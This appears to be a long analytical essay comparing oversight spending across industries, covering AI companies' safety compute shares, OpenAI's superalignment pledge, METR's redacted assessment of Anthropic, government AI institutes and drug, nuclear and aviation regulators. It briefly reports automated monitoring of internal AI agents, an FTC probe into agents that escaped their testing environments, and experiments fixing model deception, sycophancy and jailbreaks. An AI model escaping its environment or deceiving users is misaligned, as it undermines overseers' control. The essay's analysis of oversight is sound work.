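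Compliance is also weak in neighbouring Maharashtra, where more than half of about 13,200 official pollution tests from 2012 to 2018 exceeded the limits (Sudarshan 2023). If inspectors there also concentrate on suspected polluters, this share overstates the violation rate at a typical plant.

The findings on false reporting led to clear recommendations for improving audits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, which credits the board's close involvement from the start. That involvement is also a reason for caution, because other regulators may be less willing to act on the results than one that invites researchers to test its auditors.

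Later projects by members of the same team have focused on information and incentives. IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* lists evaluations of emissions trading and of a public star rating for plants in Maharashtra. The rating scheme had expanded from 79 industries to 269. The researchers also began an experiment with sensors that continuously send pollution readings to the regulator. Microeconomic Insights warns that better readings might not be enough, because India's pollution limits apply to samples that inspectors take in person. The regulator might still have no legal power to penalise a plant that a sensor showed was far over the limit.

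## What AI companies spend on safety

Outsiders know little about what AI companies spend on oversight, and most of what they know comes from the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, seems to be the most detailed disclosure so far. Its compute figures cover July 13 to 20, 2026. Safety work took 6% of research and development (R&D) compute, or one chip-hour for about every 16 used for other R&D. Research led by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes, and the two categories can overlap because Claude can also do safety research.

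### How Anthropic arrived at 6%

Anthropic used a classifier, a program that assigns labels, to sort its uses of compute into categories. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's disclosure, an outsider would need the category definitions and a chance to rerun the classifier on a random sample to check the result.

Small labelling errors matter a good deal because safety is a small category. Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of safety work but also labels 2% of everything else as safety. A reported 6% would then mean a true share of about 4.5%, and nearly a third of the compute labelled as safety would be something else. Even a perfect classifier's results would depend on how safety work is defined, and researchers disagree about where capability work begins.

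A share of R&D compute leaves out salaries and the compute that serves customers. It presumably also leaves out the classifiers that screen customers' requests for misuse, since these run as part of the service. It is harder to guess whether it includes the monitoring of Anthropic's own AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). In August about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most-used internal platform, 박정환 reports. Automated monitors covered all the agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. Fifty reviews a week is little work for a company of Anthropic's size, so this kind of oversight would barely show up in a staff count, although running the monitors takes compute.

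One week is also a short sample, because companies train large models in bursts. Suppose safety researchers use 60 units of compute every week. If all other R&D uses 940 units during a big training run and 440 after it ends, safety's share rises from 6% to 12% though safety work hasn't changed. The July figure is good evidence that safety used far less than a third of Anthropic's R&D compute that week. It can't show whether the share is rising or falling, and a company that chooses which week to publish could pick a flattering one. A yearly total would avoid both problems.

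### Converting the share to dollars

You's estimate of nearly $10 billion for Anthropic's third-quarter compute and infrastructure amounts to almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Part of this spending goes to serving customers, and Anthropic did not say how much goes to research when it published the 6% figure. The table shows what safety compute would cost under three assumptions about the research portion, if the July week was typical of the quarter.

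| Research portion of compute spending | R&D compute in the quarter | Safety compute in the quarter | Safety as a share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3 billion | $180 million | 1.8% |
| 50% | $5 billion | $300 million | 3.0% |
| 70% | $7 billion | $420 million | 4.2% |

Over a year, the range would be roughly $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion.

The lowest row is probably too low. According to Epoch AI, training models accounted for 42% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025. Those expenses included salaries and other costs besides compute, so training must have accounted for more than 42% of the compute bill. Training's share of compute could have fallen since then if serving customers grew faster than research.

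More recent figures also support the higher rows. According to R&D World, Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026, or about $4.9 billion a quarter. R&D budgets normally include researchers' pay as well as compute. If three-quarters of Anthropic's was compute, and that part grew fourfold a year like the company's overall compute spending, R&D compute would have reached about $6.1 billion in the third quarter. The 6% for safety would then be about $370 million.

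Total safety spending depends more on what counts as safety than on the research portion. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company used 4% of its total compute for classifiers that detect misuse. If Anthropic did the same, the classifiers would cost about $400 million a quarter and could more than double the total. Salaries would matter less, since every 100 safety researchers paid $1 million a year each would add $25 million a quarter.

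### Counting people and papers

A compute share also leaves out work that needs few chips. Westover and Sheffield regard such work as negligible when the aim is to slow AI development, but a safety researcher can spend a year designing a test and use hardly any compute.

Staff counts would capture that work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Olson called this a rough estimate, and any such count would be rough because job titles don't reliably show who works on safety. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may belong to a product team, and a security engineer who protects a model from theft may not be counted as safety staff.

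Narrow definitions of safety work give much smaller numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 people at the company were working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), down from about 30. AGI means AI that can do most of what people can. His count leaves out people who work on the safety of current products.

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, reported that one of the company's safety teams had grown by 39% in the previous year and by another 37% so far that year. These are fast rates for a research group, but the team could still have shrunk as a share of the company if the company's budget grew faster.

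Published papers are easier to count than staff. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classed 1,178 (12.5%) of 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 as work on safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, so the 12.5% includes university research.

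Even a figure for the companies alone would probably overstate their safety effort, because a company gains little from keeping safety research secret but can lose a lot by publishing its best methods for making models more capable. If 6% of a company's projects are about safety, and it publishes 80% of those but only 10% of the rest, safety papers will make up about a third of its publications. The company could raise that share without doing more safety work by publishing less capabilities research.

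The next table shows how much the ratio depends on the measure. The second and third rows use the range of research portions from the dollar estimate. The third row also assumes that misuse classifiers take 4% of all compute.

| What is compared with safety | Amount per unit of safety |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's other R&D compute | 16 |
| All of Anthropic's other compute, including compute that serves customers | 23 to 55 |
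| Anthropic's other R&D compute, if misuse classifiers count as safety | 5 to 8 |
| Other papers on generative AI, from companies and universities | 7 |

The third row comes closest to the ratio of oversight spending to capability spending, because it counts monitoring as well as research and leaves out the cost of serving customers. It also depends most on an invented number. Anthropic could resolve this uncertainty by publishing its research portion and the compute its classifiers use.

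### What the other companies disclose

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to have published a comparable share. The amounts could be very large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so moving 1% of OpenAI's compute to safety would redirect roughly 0.1% to 0.15% of the world's total.

Securities filings are of limited help because American accounting rules require a company to report its total R&D expense but not how much of it went to safety. For Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet, that total also covers products that have little to do with frontier AI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has now filed an S-1, the document in which a company describes its business and finances before it sells shares to the public. A figure for the proportion of spending that goes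 to safety would deserve more trust in an S-1 than in a blog post, because investors can sue over false statements in an S-1.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

The best-known promise about safety spending dates from July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a new team at OpenAI to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. They aimed to solve the problem within four years and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to it.

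The words "to date" limited the promise, because OpenAI's compute was growing quickly. By one estimate (You), the company's spending on compute roughly triples each year. If OpenAI used one unit of compute in the first year of the pledge and tripled its use each year, it would use 40 units over four years (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). If the compute it had secured by July 2023 could supply one unit a year throughout, a fifth of that would come to 0.8 units over the four years, or 2% of the total. In the last year, the share would be only 0.7%.

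The wording also allowed a smaller commitment. Fortune reported in May 2024 that people familiar with the team did not know whether the team was due 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, totaling 20%. On the second reading, the pledge would come to 0.5% of OpenAI's compute over the period. Both results would triple if OpenAI had already contracted for three times as much compute as it was using, which is possible for a company expanding so fast.

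OpenAI did not deliver even this, according to about half a dozen anonymous sources who spoke to Fortune. They said that the team's compute never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike, who led the team, made a similar complaint publicly, writing that it had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever and Leike had both resigned earlier that month, and OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

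Five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote in August 2024 that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. OpenAI told the senators that the commitment had always covered more than one team.

The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it reserved the compute for controlling superhuman AI, and described that work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe. Under Altman's version, those efforts could count toward the 20%. His version also dropped the words "to date", so read literally, the 20% applied to all of OpenAI's compute, which in the example above is eight units instead of 0.8.

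The later promise could therefore be ten times as large as the earlier one, or much easier to meet, depending on what OpenAI counts as safety. A company that counted its misuse classifiers and all its training against harmful answers as safety might get much of the way to 20% without funding any research on superhuman AI. Neither statement gave a total amount of compute or a way to measure the safety share. The four years end in July 2027, and without these details nobody outside OpenAI will be able to tell whether it kept its word.

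### What outsiders can check

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has had unusually close access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and AI use. This work took about half a person-year, which is tiny compared with a compute bill of nearly $10 billion a quarter.

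METR studied the speed of development, not the share devoted to safety. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase, and METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

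This affects how to interpret the 6%. If models improve twice as fast, they advance as much during a six-month safety study as they previously would have in a year. A constant share of compute would then provide less protection, unless AI speeds up safety research just as much.

The results of an outside assessment can also vary widely with the choice of method. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it analysed the test scores, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

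Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since a description of what speeds up research could help competitors speed up theirs. But the same power would let a company remove evidence because it was embarrassing, and readers could not tell which reason was behind a redaction.

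METR had negotiated some protection against this: the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

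Access to unpublished documents made a difference in one case. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speedup of research from AI that fell short of a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with these figures, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to a doubling.

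METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety rules, and it was able to publish that disagreement.

METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of the company's models for the work, so it avoided the main conflict of interest of the auditors in Gujarat, who depended on the plants for their fees. Anthropic still controlled what METR could see and publish, and an assessor who hoped to be invited back would have some reason to soften its criticism.

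Checking the safety share should be easier than measuring the speed of research, because an auditor can take a random sample. If an auditor sampled 1,000 of Anthropic's R&D chip-hours and found that 60 had gone to safety, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 4.5% to 7.5%. If the auditor found the same share in a sample of 10,000, the interval would be about 5.5% to 6.5%. The auditor could publish the result without revealing what the research was about, which would remove most of the reason for redactions.

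Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They are supposed to monitor figures such as the compute shares and report incidents. A random sample would let them catch wrong labels, but not chips missing from the company's records. To detect missing chips, they would also need an independent total to compare with the records, such as the bills from Anthropic's compute suppliers. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) similarly notes that a company could evade limits on AI research by using compute that nobody monitors.

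## Government spending on AI oversight, compared with drugs, nuclear power and aviation

Most public bodies that test frontier AI depend on developers' cooperation, as METR did at Anthropic, and have small budgets. The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year (about $88 million), while Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026. Regulators of medicines, nuclear power and aircraft have more money relative to their industries and can keep products off the market.

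### Who tests and regulates frontier AI

The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation within a government department, reports that it has more than 100 technical staff, priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities and more than £15 million for grants. Companies let it test leading models before release. It has no legal power to demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone, so a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

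In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's annual budget would be £186 million if all of that arrives in one year, or £96 million if it is spread over four. The money is part of a package of about £600 million, most of it for defence against health and security threats from AI. The largest portion goes to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million in free use of their models for the biosecurity work.

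The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The clearest public figure for its budget dates from fiscal 2024, when Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The center tests models under voluntary agreements and can't penalise developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed an executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but an executive order can't give an agency money or fining powers that Congress hasn't provided.

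The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers. It is part of the European Commission and has more than 125 staff, though many of them promote AI or work on other policies. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able under the EU's AI Act to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

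California and New York also have laws on frontier AI. Both require developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' capabilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and developers report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither state seems to publish a separate budget for this work.

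The maximum European fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. Anthropic has called for stronger penalties, proposing that governments be able to block dangerous deployments and impose fines that depend on global revenue and rise for repeat offenders. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

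### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four things that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
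- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Some already take some of these steps or had promised to, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

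The companies would pay for all this themselves, and it need not cost much by their standards. If each of the six spent $15 million a year on outside evaluators, the total of $90 million would slightly exceed the UK institute's present budget. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may act as an assessor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so it is less clear what the money would buy. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter standards, but the auditors in Gujarat show why these definitions matter. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

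The accord provides no enforcement capacity, penalties or timeline, and Trump called it "morally binding". He suggested that about ten people would watch over the enterprise, and five days later he named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force. Stan reports that the force has no budget or legal authority.

One of the four, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has its own staff and powers. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might be able to pursue a signatory that falsely claimed to follow the accord, but this would be difficult while the accord leaves so many terms undefined.

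The accord could still lead to stronger measures, since it says its steps might later become law. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocates steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development.

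### Oversight ratios in four industries

The table compares public oversight budgets with the size of the industries they cover. The budget and industry figures come from slightly different years, so the ratios are approximate.

| Public oversight budget | Denominator | Ratio | Companies' own safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute: $88 million | Anthropic's R&D: $19.5 billion a year | 0.45% | 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute |
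| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: up to $10 million (2024, predecessor) | Anthropic's R&D: $19.5 billion a year | 0.05% | 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute |
| Food and Drug Administration, human drugs: $2.0 billion (2021) | Drug companies' R&D: $83 billion (2019) | 2.4% | Human trials: about 70% of direct development costs |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission: $944 million (2024) | Nuclear electricity revenue: about $31 billion | 3% | Safety systems: about 25% of a plant's capital cost |
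| Federal Aviation Administration, all aviation safety: $1.6 billion (2023) | R&D at Boeing and Airbus: $6.9 billion (2023) | 24% | Delegated checks: about $1.8 billion a year |
| Federal Aviation Administration, aircraft certification only: about $300 million | R&D at Boeing and Airbus: $6.9 billion (2023) | 4% | Delegated checks: about $1.8 billion a year |

The AI ratios overstate government spending on oversight relative to development because they count only one company's research budget. Adding a second company with the same budget would halve them. To match the ratio for drugs, governments would need to spend about $470 million a year on AI oversight, even if Anthropic were the only company counted.

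Human drugs accounted for 33% of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) $6.1 billion budget in fiscal 2021, according to an agency fact sheet. The figure for companies' research comes from the Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2021). Most drug research spending goes to testing. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) estimated direct costs of $1.4 billion per approved drug, including failures, of which $965 million went to human trials. These trials test whether a drug works as well as whether it is safe, so only part of that money is spent on safety. If the same share of the industry's research money, about 70%, goes to trials, companies spend nearly $30 on them for every dollar the FDA spends on drugs.

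The revenue figure for nuclear power is an estimate. The Energy Information Administration reports that American reactors generated 775 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, and the table assumes a price of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 6 cents, the ratio would be 2%. Revenue is also a different kind of denominator from research spending. Americans spent $378 billion on retail prescription drugs in 2021, according to official health accounts, so the FDA's drug budget was about 0.5% of revenue. Relative to revenue, nuclear power gets around six times as much public spending on oversight as drugs.

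Aviation has the highest ratio because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also oversees airlines, pilots and mechanics, whose costs are not included in the denominator. Its certification service, which approves aircraft designs, is a better comparison with AI testing. The service has about 1,300 of the more than 7,000 aviation safety staff, and the $300 million in the table assumes that it gets the same share of the funding. Boeing and Airbus also do military research, and other companies make aircraft and engines too, so the 4% could be quite inaccurate.

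These ratios show what governments chose to spend, not the return on spending more. The FDA could be underfunded at 2.4%, or the nuclear regulator overfunded at 3%.

### Fees from the industry

Governments can pay for a larger regulator by charging the companies it regulates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers most of its budget this way. In fiscal 2024 it charged an annual fee of more than $5 million per operating reactor and billed for individual reviews at $317 an hour. A company that pays such a fee can't choose its inspector or withhold payment after a bad report, unlike a company that hires its own auditor.

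Researchers have studied the effects of drug fees the longest. By the early 1990s the FDA had too few reviewers, and new drugs often waited more than two years for a decision. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay when they apply for approval, and the FDA commits to deadlines. By fiscal 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data had reached $4.3 million. To stop Congress from replacing taxpayers' money with the fees, the law lets the FDA spend them only if its ordinary funding for drug review stays above a minimum.

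The fees helped the FDA roughly double its staff reviewing new drugs, from about 1,300 full-time posts in 1992 to about 2,500 in 2004, according to the agency's figures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Carpenter and colleagues (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, attributed the faster reviews to the number of staff and found that the source of the money mattered little, so reviews could have been about as fast if taxpayers had paid for the extra staff.

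It is less clear whether drugs became less safe. GAO found that the FDA withdrew a larger share of drugs for safety reasons after 1992, but the size of the difference depended on which years it compared. *Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt and colleagues, 2005) found no significant change in withdrawals. *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals* (Frank and colleagues, 2014) also counted the FDA's most serious warnings. Within 16 years of approval, 26.7% of the drugs approved after the law had received a new warning of this kind or left the market, compared with 21.2% of earlier ones. The increase could come from hastier reviews, riskier kinds of drugs or better monitoring after approval.

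*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drug approvals bunched in the last two months before an FDA review deadline. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for those drugs as for drugs approved at other times, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8 and FDA staff disputed the underlying data. If reviewers do rush to meet deadlines, a fee-funded AI regulator could avoid the problem by not promising decision dates.

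The faster reviews were probably worthwhile, even with some loss of safety. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs the FDA later withdrew caused the loss of at most 56,000. The comparison favours speed because many patients were waiting for treatment. Releasing an AI model a few months earlier could bring a much smaller benefit, or a much larger one if the model speeds up medical research.

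The law initially let the FDA spend the fees only on reviewing drugs before approval, not on monitoring them for harm afterwards. Congress relaxed this limit in 2002 and removed it in 2007. An AI regulator with the same restriction could use fees to test models before release but would need other funding to investigate incidents.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

For decades, the FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees to check their companies' work on its behalf. Boeing appoints the engineers who check its work, and the FAA decides which checks to keep for itself. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the delegated work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The $1.8 billion is about six times the estimated budget of the FAA's certification service, so a count of public spending alone leaves out most of the checking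 in aviation.

Elwell testified after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. The software acted on one sensor at a time, so a single failure could activate it.

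Boeing first designed the MCAS software for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the plane's stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing did not properly explain the change to the FAA. Boeing had also withheld that a pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic.

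By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the aircraft to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did delegated work. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents had seen potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The employees who knew the most therefore had reasons to keep quiet, and the FAA had too few staff to find out what they knew.

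Employing another 100 FAA engineers on the project for five years, at $250,000 each a year, would have cost $125 million. Boeing's direct losses from the crisis exceeded $20 billion, so the engineers would have been worthwhile if they had reduced the probability of such a crisis by 0.6 percentage points, even without counting any lives saved.

But more staff might not have been enough. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts on other safety questions after Boeing objected. Officials also knew enough to act sooner, as in the Silicon Valley Bank case. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

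Delegation's overall record is also much better than this case suggests. GAO reported in 2004 that people and companies outside the FAA did more than 90% of its certification work, and American air travel was already very safe. In December 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual employees whom large manufacturers appoint to do this work. Most AI oversight will probably also rely on company staff, because they know the systems best. But under the accord, unlike in aviation, no agency can take back the checks or halt the product's use.

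### What nuclear safety costs

People sometimes say the nuclear industry devotes 20% to 30% of its capital costs to safety. Similarly, the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, says in *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* that safety systems make up about a quarter of the capital cost of Western reactors. That is plausible for equipment such as emergency cooling and containment structures, but it doesn't include every cost that safety adds.

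Safety rules also make ordinary parts more expensive, because builders have to document and inspect them to a higher standard. Suppose a plant costs $10 billion, including $2.5 billion for safety systems, and that these standards add 20% to the cost of everything else. The remaining $7.5 billion would have been $6.25 billion without them, so safety costs $3.75 billion in total, or 37.5% of the plant's cost.

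Some estimates imply a far higher share. Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that changing regulations had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation. If so, regulation accounted for three-quarters of the cost, and the 20% to 30% claim is reasonable only for dedicated safety equipment. That claim is also about the cost of building a plant, so it can't be compared directly with the share of AI research devoted to safety.

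Cohen's account is also the basis for an argument that nuclear regulation has caused deaths. According to Cohen, regulators kept adding requirements during the 1970s, including to plants already under construction, so builders had to tear out finished work and pay interest through years of delay. Utilities then built coal plants instead. In *Electricity generation and health*, Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimated that air pollution from coal power in Europe caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours), compared with less than 0.1 for nuclear power.

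A large reactor produces nearly 8 terawatt-hours a year, so if reactor safety rules cause a utility to build a coal plant of that kind instead, about 190 more people die each year. Few safety improvements at a single reactor could save as many lives. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, estimated that if nuclear power had kept growing at its earlier pace, it could have prevented between 4.2 million and 9.5 million deaths worldwide by 2015. That estimate assumes that costs would have kept falling and that countries would have wanted all the additional reactors, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

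Defenders of regulation reply that safety rules explain only part of the increase in costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, contributed more than half of the rise from 1976 to 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Productivity at recent projects was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

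This evidence weakens Cohen's estimate but doesn't refute it. Supervisors may have spent much of their time on paperwork that the rules required. Late rule changes can also lower productivity, but so can poor management. The two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original budget. Construction began with an incomplete design, and the main contractor later went bankrupt.

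The possible losses from an accident also justify considerable spending. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, or about $190 billion. A rule that cost $100 million at each of America's 94 reactors would cost $9.4 billion in total. It would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one such accident over the reactors' remaining lives by 5 percentage points, but not if it lowered the chance by 1 point. A regulator has to estimate that reduction for each new rule and can't get it from the industry's average safety record.

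## What additional AI safety work achieves

Nobody has estimated how much another dollar of AI safety work lowers the chance of a serious accident. The closest evidence comes from a few experiments on known faults in AI models and on how well models choose research projects.

### Searching for fixes to known faults

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, or ways a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). The faulty models were small ones that anyone can download.

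For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, then five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, searched for a fix for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, use it to train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and submit the result for scoring on three to five benchmarks. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions did not count.

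For all ten failures, scores rose during the search. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents cost about $130 over 6.4 hours, plus the cost of the chips. The researchers earned $150 an hour for up to eight hours each, or up to $1,200 per idea.

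The difference in cost is striking, but the comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the agents' result. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore also ran simulated conversations that were not used to choose the methods, and the agents' methods still beat the untrained models in almost all of them.

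The returns to such a search may fall quickly. If every attempt were an independent draw from a bell curve, the best of 10 would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 150 about 2.6 and the best of 300 about 2.9, so doubling the budget from 150 attempts to 300 would add little. The agents probably did better than this because they could build on each other's results. In a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23% to 17% when they could not see those results, though the test compared single runs.

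The agents also relied on earlier human research. Nearly all of their methods for sycophancy built on the same published idea. Removing the literature survey lowered the share of the gap they closed from 29% to 21%, again in single runs. The low cost of these fixes therefore leaves out some of the spending on research done years ago.

A smaller trial was closer to a company's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit that covered only the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet was optimising for this audit, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did.

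### Faults that no benchmark measures

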